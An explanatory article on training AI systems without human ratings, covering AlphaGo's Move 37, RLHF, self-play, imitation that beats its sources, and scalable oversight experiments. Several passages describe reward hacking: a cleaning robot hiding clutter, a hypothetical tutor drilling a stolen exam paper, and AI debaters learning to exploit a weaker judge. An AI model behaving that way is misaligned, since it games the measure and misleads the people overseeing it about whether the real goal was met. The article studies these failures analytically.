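# Training AI without human feedback: what systems discover and what is lost

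## Where people enter an AI system's training, and what removing them means

An AI system can learn how to act from people or from the results of its own attempts. People can give it games to imitate, score its answers to questions, or take over the car it is driving when it makes a mistake. It can also learn without that help, as when a program plays Go against itself many thousands of times and records who won. Most training combines the two. The dispute is over whether people who judge a system's actions while it learns keep it from finding good strategies that they would have rejected, and over what is lost when they stop judging.

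The best-known case is a move by AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, in its March 2016 match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, quotes an interview in which David Silver, one of the program's developers, recalls that players suspected the operator of making a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the move is now part of what Go players know.

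If a strong professional had marked each of AlphaGo's moves good or bad during training, they would probably have marked this move bad, and the program would have learned to avoid it. That is a guess, though a fair one given how the onlookers reacted. AlphaGo still learned from people, even though they didn't judge its moves, because it began by imitating human experts and only afterwards improved by playing against itself.

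Silver is now a co-founder of Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up valued at $5 billion. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), the company wants to build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

### Policies, rewards and self-play

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function containing numbers that training adjusts. The network takes in a description of the situation, such as a board position or a camera image, and outputs a probability for each available action.

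The simplest way to train a network is by imitation. Engineers collect records of what people did, such as games, driving logs and pages of text. For each recorded situation, they treat the person's actual choice as the answer and adjust the network to give it a higher probability.

In reinforcement learning, the system learns from a number called the reward instead of from correct answers. It tries something, receives the reward, and shifts its policy towards whatever brought more of it. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. Training maximises the expected total reward over a whole attempt, $E[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T]$, so an action that earns nothing immediately can still be right if it leads to reward later. In Go, an extreme case, every move earns zero until the game ends, when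 a win brings +1 and a loss −1. The system must also try actions it does not yet favour, because it can't otherwise learn their value, and this is how it can find strategies that nobody showed it.

Human opponents are slow, so a system can learn a game through self-play instead, which means playing against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). The policy plays both sides, training shifts it towards the choices that won, and the updated policy plays the next round. Many versions keep a pool of older policies and draw opponents from it, since a policy that beats its latest copy may still lose to an earlier one, much as in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned by self-play alone, starting from completely random play and using no human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo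 Zero*).

### Learning from human ratings

Go has a rule for deciding who won, but there is no such rule for judging how well a robot has scrambled an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues use this example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. An engineer would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a formula that only roughly fits the task can produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. They instead learned the reward from people's choices between examples of behaviour. A system may need thousands of hours of practice, too much for a person to score every action, so a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices and does the scoring.

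The work goes round in a loop. The policy acts, in a video game or a simulated robot body. The software picks out pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, marks them as equal, or reports being unable to compare them. The reward model gives a number to each moment of each clip, adds the numbers up to totals $R_A$ and $R_B$, and converts the totals into a probability that the person prefers clip A:

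$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

When the reward model gives two clips equal total rewards, it predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer either one. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, allowing for the person to answer at random one time in ten. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to score highly on the current reward model, which produces new clips to compare. With about an hour of a person's time, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people recognise easily but would struggle to write a reward for.

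Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to a chat-style language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from these rankings to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels adjusted the language model to score well with the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues write that the finished model, InstructGPT, had learned the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

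A contractor who ranks two answers sees the text but not what happens to a user who acts on it. This kind of reward is called advance approval because it depends on how good an action looks to a judge who has not seen its consequences. An outcome reward depends on what happened after the action, and people can supply this kind too. Silver and Sutton, who argue for outcome rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, write in a footnote that "Experience and human data are not exact opposites." In their example, a person who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies an outcome reward, whereas an expert who judges the recipe is approving in advance.

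### Four places where people enter

People enter training in four places: they supply examples to imitate, give ratings that serve as reward, correct the system while it learns, and design the task. Researchers who classify human input tend to omit task design. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists reward, action and demonstration, and *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) has a nearly equivalent list of preferences, demonstrations and corrective actions.

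People can take part in training by correcting a system as it practises. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an operator watches a robot arm practise a task such as assembling a computer motherboard. When the arm goes wrong, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller, and steers it back. From a takeover, a method can learn that the robot was doing badly and what a person did instead, and methods differ in which of these they use. The system of Luo and colleagues stores the operator's movements alongside demonstrations and uses them to update the policy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method that treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the quality of the operator's movements matters less. Training with human corrections is current practice. In *ReF-HIL*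 (2026), a robot arm begins each task with 20 successful human demonstrations and then practises under an operator's corrections.

A takeover can also leave the policy unchanged. If a safety driver grabs the wheel of a fully trained self-driving car and prevents a crash, but nobody feeds the episode back into training, the car is as likely to make the same error the next day. This kind of supervision limits what a finished system does but doesn't change what it has learned, so it cannot account for a strategy that training found or missed. Engineers can have the same person supervise the system and correct it during training, or they can separate the two roles. *UniIntervene++*, for instance, keeps a person ready to take over as a safety backstop and gives the job of timing and choosing corrections to a second program that learns alongside the robot's policy. A company can therefore train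 a product without human ratings and still have people oversee it.

Design is the only point at which people enter the training of every system. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists in its methods section the knowledge the team supplied. They gave the program the complete rules, including the legal moves in every position, and a scoring method. They chose that method because the scoring rules people use give no definite result when a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. The team also matched the network to the 19-by-19 board and built in the rule that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing about the game. To have the same program learn a different game, people would have to replace these items.

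The same holds for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to reason using a checkable reward, which a program assigns by testing the answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), people chose problems in mathematics, coding and logic that a program could check. They also wrote a template that asks for reasoning before the answer, and gave a correct answer and a correct format equal weight in the reward.

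People still have to design the training, because reinforcement learning needs a number to increase and somebody has to decide which number. The rules of Go already settled this for the game, but a fitness assistant has no such rules. Silver and Sutton, who want much less human judgement in training, propose that the assistant's user state the goal, that a neural network combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and that the user's reports of satisfaction adjust the combination over time. Engineers could hand the choice of reward to another AI system, but they would still have to choose and instruct that system. "Removing people" can therefore only mean removing examples, ratings or corrections, and each removal leaves designers with more to settle in advance. Without raters to object to a bad strategy, for example, the rules or the reward must already exclude it.

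| System | Examples | Ratings as reward | Corrections | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Expert games | None | None | Rules, scoring, hand-made board features |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | None | None | Rules, scoring, board grid, symmetries |
| InstructGPT (chat model) | Web text, sample answers | Contractors' rankings | None | Choice of prompts and contractors |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Human text in the base model | None | None | Problems, answer checks, template |
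| Robot arm of Luo and colleagues | 20–30 demonstrations | None; a classifier marks success | Operator takeovers | Task, controller, success classifier |

AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero differ more than their names suggest, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other. AlphaGo Zero's network started with random numbers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero started as a language model already trained on a vast quantity of human writing. DeepSeek left out only the later steps, in which a model imitates worked examples of reasoning or learns from people's preferences.

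Engineers can also combine several entry points. The robots that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π\*0.6* learn from demonstrations, labels that record how each attempt turned out, and operators' takeovers, all in one procedure. When such a robot does something new, engineers need a separate experiment, with one source of data removed, to find out which source led to the behavior.

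### What it means for people to reject a strategy

The phrase "a good strategy that people would have turned down" can describe three different situations, and the case for removing people from training differs in each.

People may reject a strategy at first but accept it after seeing its result. Top poker players long ignored the strategy of making huge bets into small pots, which they associated with bad players, until the program Libratus beat them with such bets in 2017. Noam Brown, who led Libratus's development, recounts this in Dharna and colleagues' collection. A judge who blocks such a strategy during training is wrong by the judge's own standards. Training on outcomes can correct this error, provided the outcome is what people care about, as in a game played to win.

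In other cases people fully understand a strategy and still reject it because it conflicts with something they value. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for how little clutter is visible, so it hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Showing the owner the result will not help, because the owner objects to the result itself. Visible clutter is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what is wanted. The robot is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. Without a person to object, training on this reward will make the robot better at hiding things.

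Sometimes nobody judges the strategy because nobody can follow it. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, when a person could not compare two clips, the software left that pair out of the data. The reward model still scores such behaviour by extrapolating from clips that people could compare. Taking people out of training removes no judgement in these cases, because they never gave one. The score that remains, from a reward model or a measured outcome, has to be good enough to rely on alone.

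A rater cannot easily tell these situations apart, because a stone on the fifth line and a mug under the table both look wrong. Seeing the consequences often helps, but Dharna and colleagues describe a case that remains unclear even then. Markus Zijlstra is an expert at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and has played against Diplodocus, a program from Meta. Playing Germany, the program favoured an opening that builds fleets and leaves the western border weak, in effect relying on France not to attack. Zijlstra has seen it work and suspects that experienced players, himself included, would raise their average results by adopting it. He still does not play it in full, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game in which he would otherwise have done well. Reinforcement learning aims for the best average result, while Zijlstra also cares about avoiding disasters. His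 caution could be a habit that he would do better to drop, or a preference that the reward left out, and the program's results do not show which.

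## The argument that human judgement limits what a system can learn

Silver and Sutton want outcome rewards because they think advance approval keeps a system from finding strategies that people undervalue. Their 2025 chapter is mostly a forecast of AI systems that learn for months or years from what happens to them, and this argument takes up only a few paragraphs of it. Relying on advance approval, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". The argument has five steps:

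1. People who rate a system's actions do so before they have seen the consequences.
2. Some good strategies look bad to them at that point.
3. Training on ratings steers a system away from whatever the raters mark down, so the system cannot settle on those strategies.
4. A measured outcome is the same whether or not anyone expected the strategy to work, so it carries no such bias.
5. Training on measured outcomes therefore allows better strategies than training on advance approval.

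A separate premise is that a system that only imitates human examples cannot do better than the people who produced them. Silver and Sutton put this cautiously, writing that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. They imagine that a system that learned to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events by spirits, while one that learned from the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved on from each way of thinking by running experiments, which a system that only imitates never does.

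Their example of a system that gets past this limit is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a formal proving system. The case against ratings therefore allows a system to learn from human examples, as long as it can go beyond them.

### Sutton's earlier argument

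*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first and is satisfying. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, using search and learning, which keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

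Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. His next example is Go, where search combined with self-play succeeded 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and the same happened in computer vision.

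In 2019 Sutton wrote about knowledge that researchers program in by hand. The 2025 chapter extends the lesson to knowledge that arrives through examples and ratings, but the history supports this extension less well. The successful speech recognisers learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and the successful vision systems learned from photographs that people had labelled, so both cases favour learning from human data. Of Sutton's examples, only the games show programs succeeding by learning from their own play.

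Both men now lead companies that act on the argument. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn calls Europe's largest seed investment. In June it chose Google's cloud to supply chips for its "superlearners", according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). Sutton left Keen to start Oak Lab, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the lab's goal as agents that keep learning from their own experience and run on 20 watts. News coverage of the two companies up to autumn 2026 reports funding, hiring and chip deals, but no research results.

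### Five strategies for an AI tutor

Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI tutor teaching someone Spanish could use the learner's exam results as its reward. Suppose the tutor can choose from five teaching methods, each with three scores. Advance approval is the rating experienced teachers give the method before anyone tries it. The measured outcome is the learner's exam mark. The true value is how much the method benefits the learner, where zero means the learner is no better off than without a tutor. The numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

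| Strategy | What the tutor does | Advance approval | Measured outcome | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Follows a standard course | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Refined | Follows the same course with better-timed revision | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Showy | Fills the lessons with polished videos and games | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| Strange but good | Has the learner talk to strangers for weeks before any grammar | 30 | 80 | 80 |
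| Exploit | Obtains the exam paper and drills the answers | 5 | 95 | −50 |

The exploit has negative value because the learner wastes a year and ends up with a certificate for a language they can't speak. If training works perfectly, the tutor ends up using whichever strategy earns the most reward, so the choice of reward determines the result.

| Reward | Strategy chosen | True value | Lost compared with the best strategy |
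|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Showy | 40 | 40 |
| Measured outcome | Exploit | −50 | 130 |
| A perfect measure of true value | Strange but good | 80 | 0 |
| Measured outcome, but teachers veto any plan they rate below 50 | Refined | 65 | 15 |

Training on approval loses 40 points. If the teachers had misjudged only the strange course, they would have favoured the refined one and lost 15. The other 25 points are lost because they also overrate the showy course. Silver and Sutton's argument is about good strategies that raters reject, but raters can do as much damage by approving bad ones.

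Training on the exam mark is much worse here, because the tutor finds the one strategy for which the mark doesn't reflect learning. A veto prevents this but loses 15 points, and the size of the loss depends on where the teachers set the cut-off. If they veto only plans that they rate below 20, they still block the exploit but allow the strange course, and the tutor reaches 80. If they veto everything below 70, only the showy course remains. The lenient veto works because these teachers dislike cheating more than oddness. If they rated the two equally, no cut-off could block one and allow the other.

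Some algebra shows what the failures have in common. Write $V(s)$ for the true value of strategy $s$, $R(s)$ for its reward, and $e(s) = R(s) - V(s)$ for the error in the reward. Training picks a strategy $\hat{s}$ whose reward is at least as high as that of the best strategy $s^*$, so

$$V(\hat{s}) + e(\hat{s}) \ge V(s^*) + e(s^*)$$

and therefore

$$V(s^*) - V(\hat{s}) \le e(\hat{s}) - e(s^*)$$

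The left side of the second line is the loss, which can arise only when errors differ between strategies. If a teacher marks every plan 20 points too low, the errors on the right cancel and nothing is lost. The teachers overrate the showy course by 35 points and underrate the strange one by 50, so choosing by approval could lose up to 85 points and actually loses 40. The exam scores the exploit 145 points too high and the strange course correctly, so choosing by exam score could lose up to 145 points and actually loses 130. Whether outcome rewards are better than ratings therefore depends on which has more uneven errors on a particular task, and that can't be determined from the argument alone.

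### Testing the argument about ratings

The claim that raters judge before they see the consequences applies to the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers. It applies less well to the people who taught a simulated robot to backflip, because the clips they compared showed whether the robot landed.

Some good strategies do look bad beforehand, as AlphaGo's shoulder hit and Libratus's huge poker bets show. Two cases don't show how common such strategies are, though, and people can often judge what they cannot do. Someone who would never finish a hard sudoku, for example, can check a completed one in a minute. Silver and Sutton therefore overstate the limit when they write later in the chapter that, with human-centred training, "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". In the tutoring example, perhaps no teacher ever thought of the refined course, but if teachers who see the plan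 rate it above the textbook, a system trained on their approval can discover it. Such a system is limited to what people can recognise as good, which may be well above what they can do or invent.

Experts recognize a good strategy most easily when they can inspect its result quickly. This is harder in Go, where the effect of a stone may not appear for a hundred moves, and in teaching, where the exam may come a year after the lesson plan. Experts then rely on rules of thumb that usually predict success, but an unusual strategy breaks those rules whether it is brilliant or foolish.

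The next step, that a system "cannot" settle on what raters mark down, holds only if the ratings reach the system accurately and nothing else contributes to its reward. A reward model may overrate the strange course by accident, and the tutor could then settle on it. But the same inaccuracy could also lead it to settle on the exploit, so this is hardly an argument for ratings. Designers can also combine the two rewards, for example by averaging approval and exam mark. The refined course then gets 65, the textbook 60, the showy course 57.5, the strange one 55 and the exploit 50. With this reward, the tutor would choose the refined course, avoiding both bad choices but missing the best strategy.

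Rewarding a measured outcome does not penalise odd strategies. An exam mark, for example, does not depend on how strange the learner's course of study was. But an exam mark is a proxy, as are most of the other signals that Silver and Sutton list as possible rewards, including profit, likes, sales and energy consumption. They agree that a single signal is not enough and propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes strongly disagrees that this problem is close to being solved.

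Outcomes also take time to observe. A teacher can rate a lesson plan in minutes, but the exam mark may take a year to arrive, and the tutor can only learn that the showy course is worth 40 by teaching it to somebody. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs real-world trials, which take time. They present this as a possible brake on AI that improves itself, but it also limits how far outcome rewards can replace ratings where trials are slow or can hurt people.

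A weaker version of the conclusion holds. A system rewarded for outcomes can reach strategies that people would have rejected if asked to approve them in advance, but how good those strategies are depends on how the outcomes are measured.

### How imitators can beat the people they copy

The premise about imitation is false as a general rule. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks, similar to language models, on written records of online chess games. They used one network each for games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each network learned only to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each network's own rating by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of difficulty.

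The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a network chooses a move from its probabilities. At temperature 1, the network plays each move about as often as the people in its data would. Lower temperatures favour the more likely moves, and near zero the network almost always plays the most likely one. At near-zero temperature, the network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained only on games by players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

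At temperature 1 the premise is correct, and Zhang and colleagues prove it for an idealised case. Suppose that $k$ players contribute equally to the data for every position. A perfect imitator plays the mixture of their habits, $\bar{f}$, so its expected result is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A network that chooses moves as often as its human players do can perform no better on average than the best of them. At a low temperature, it instead chooses the most popular move almost every time, which amounts to taking a vote. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, most players still choose a sound move in each position, so a network that follows the majority avoids nearly all of their blunders.

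Voting can make a group of judges more accurate than any one of them. If three judges each choose the right one of two answers 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With five such judges, the figure rises to 68.3 percent.

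Their errors have to differ for this to work. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is right 60 percent of the time, the same as each judge alone. Shared errors may explain why the third chess network, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in common positions varied less in that dataset than in the other two. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Perhaps stronger players share their remaining weaknesses, which a vote among them cannot remove.

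Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each of the three judges is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time. With more than two possible answers, however, a group can be right even when nearly everyone in it is wrong, if their wrong answers differ. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed up the chess work with invented facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest, then trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. The model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right answer was usually the most common.

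Abreu and colleagues describe two further ways an imitator can surpass its sources. If people write mostly about what they understand, it can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, and so know more than any of them. It can also combine facts even if no one person knows them all. If one person knows where someone was born and another knows which country that town is in, a model that has learned from both may be able to name the country of birth. Both ways can work even where non-experts share a misconception, because neither depends on a vote.

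None of this would get an imitator to play AlphaGo's shoulder hit. If one professional in a thousand would have played it, a network that copies professionals plays it about once in a thousand times at temperature 1, and almost never at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature removes rare good moves along with blunders, because few professionals play either. Zhang and colleagues write that their result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. In the tutoring example, a system that copies many teachers could avoid their individual lapses and combine their specialities, which might take it from the textbook course to the refined one. It would reach the strange course only if enough teachers already taught that way, or if combining their existing methods produced it.

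### Using AI to help the raters

If what people can recognise limits what a system can learn, another way past that limit is to help them recognise more, which researchers call scalable oversight. An AI system might list the flaws in an answer, break a long task into parts that a person can check, or argue against another AI system in front of a human judge. The person still supplies the rating, but with better information. For the tutor, success would mean that the teachers' approval of the strange course rises from 30 towards 80 and their approval of the showy one falls from 75 towards 40.

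The most encouraging recent result is that debates between AI models can correct people's mistaken beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three short turns each, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. A human judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but it did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead. Weighted voting among several human judges after a debate produced the largest gain, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

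These gains are real, but the judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. After the debate, individual judges were about eight points better than chance. The verdicts were not used as a reward, so the debaters did not learn from them. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

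Other recent evidence is less favourable. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a planned action is unsafe. The most common answer among groups of three unaided people was right 62.5 percent of the time, and the AI model's answer was right 65.3 percent of the time. Their errors differed enough to make combining their answers worthwhile. On 12.7 percent of all questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so somebody who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 percent.

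With the help, people's errors were more like the model's. In one version, raters saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent, but on the questions the model got wrong it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. Accuracy fell similarly with a second method, which split a task into parts and filled in the easy ones. Shi and colleagues note that these comparisons cannot prove that the help caused the change. If it did, raters agreed with the model more often where it was right but lost much of their ability to correct it, and in training those corrections are the part of their judgement that the model doesn't already have.

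*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. A person and an AI system often rely on some of the same evidence. If the person treats the system's opinion as independent, they count the shared evidence twice, and the two together can be less accurate than the person alone. In this model, even a more capable AI system can make the team worse. As with the three judges, combining opinions helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

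Help improves human judgement in some settings. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant made reviewers of court cases more accurate and cut their review time by 24 to 34 percent. The reviewers had specific legal requirements to check against documents, and the assistant gave citations. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged questions beyond their own knowledge, and the forms of help tested gave no overall advantage.

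Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at when criticism helps. A stronger AI model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its solution, and a weaker model, acting as judge, marked it right or wrong. In some runs the judge also heard from a critic. The critic improved the marking in three of five pairings of models. In one of these, the judge could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself, but its marking score rose by 14 points with the critic. Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them.

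In those three pairings, the critic made judges 7 to 10 points less likely to accept wrong answers, but the rate at which they rejected correct answers stayed roughly flat. If human raters respond in the same way, critics will lower ratings of the showy course more than they raise ratings of the strange one. Once a critic lowers approval of the showy course to 40, training on approval selects the refined course and gains 25 points of true value. Training would gain the remaining 15 points only if the teachers raised their rating of the strange course from 30 to above 65.

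## Go, chess and poker: strategies found without human examples

### Move 37

AlphaGo's shoulder hit against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, puzzled even people who had helped build the program. Marc Lanctot, one of its developers, watched the game from DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the moves. In an account that Dharna and colleagues print, Lanctot recalls that Baker paused when the stone appeared and spent some time trying to make sense of it. For the next hour or two, people in the room were unsure how the game would go. *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (Metz, 2016) reports that Lee, in Seoul, took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

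After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The figure was AlphaGo's own estimate, not a count of how often people play such moves. AlphaGo could make the estimate because it had learned to predict moves from expert games.

AlphaGo could play a move it rated so unlikely because that rating was only one factor in its choice. Google Research's *AlphaGo* explains that a policy network picked out moves worth examining and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. The policy network started with human games, while the value network learned from the results of games AlphaGo played against itself. The program looked ahead through many possible continuations, so it could choose a move that kept leading to winning positions over one that people would have preferred. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had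 a very high estimated value to make up for its low probability.

Move 37 is therefore evidence for the value of rewarding wins and searching ahead. It is only weak evidence for leaving out human games, because this version of AlphaGo had learned from them. Training on those games made the move improbable but did not rule it out.

People find such moves too. In the fourth game, Lee played Move 78, which AlphaGo had also given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and it helped him to his only win of the match.

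### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Its single network takes in the current board and the seven positions before it, and produces two outputs. The first, $p$, gives a probability to each of the 361 points on the board and to passing. The second, $v$, is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player about to move. The network starts with random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

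Before each move, the program improves on $p$ with a tree search. In training, a search consists of 1,600 simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows a line of possible moves. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest sum $Q + U$. $Q$ is the average of the network's predictions $v$ for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. $U$ is a bonus for moves that the search has hardly examined:

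$$U(s,a) = k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for move $a$ in position $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have taken that move, and $k$ is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

The bonus leads the search to try neglected moves. Suppose $k$ is 1 and 1,600 simulations have passed through a position. A favourite with a probability of 0.5 and 1,200 visits gets a bonus of $0.5 \times 40 / 1{,}201$, or about 0.017. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets $0.001 \times 40 = 0.04$. The search will now try that move unless the favourite has proved clearly better. During training, the program also mixes random noise into the probabilities for the current position, so that any legal move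 may be tried.

The search recommends moves in proportion to how often the simulations visited them, and these proportions are written $\pi$. They usually make for much stronger play than $p$, because they take account of what happens several moves later. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then determine the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

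$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network mispredicted the winner. If it gave a player $v = 0.2$ and that player won, the term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second term is large when the network's probabilities differ from those of the search. If the search gave two moves 0.7 and 0.3 while the network gave them 0.2 and 0.8, the term is 1.19. If the network matched the search exactly, it would be 0.61. The third term penalises large parameters, which discourages the network from fitting chance features of particular games.

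The process then repeats. The best version so far plays 25,000 games against itself, and the network trains on positions from the latest 500,000 games. Every 1,000 training steps, the newest version plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent.

A move that looks bad can become standard this way without anybody approving it. If the search finds that an unlikely move works, the move's share in $\pi$ exceeds its probability in $p$. Training raises that probability, so the next search examines the move sooner and more deeply. Game results keep the process in check, because $v$ is trained to predict who won.

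Silver and colleagues ran the program for three days, and it played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. That program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

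### Human games and other differences between the programs

The 100–0 score is poor evidence about the effect of training on human games, because the two programs differed in many other ways. Silver and Hassabis attribute AlphaGo Zero's much greater strength to its new learning algorithm. But Silver and colleagues also trained four network designs on the same self-play games, and a newer type of network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The combined lead of about 1,200 points would be enough to win about 999 games in 1,000.

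The match with AlphaGo Master comes closer to a fair test. Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating human games. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it also kept rollouts (fast, rough games played to the end to see who wins) and board features that people had designed by hand. Any of these differences could have held Master back, and we can't tell from AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win how much each one mattered. Master's record does show that a program can start from human games and still become much stronger than any person.

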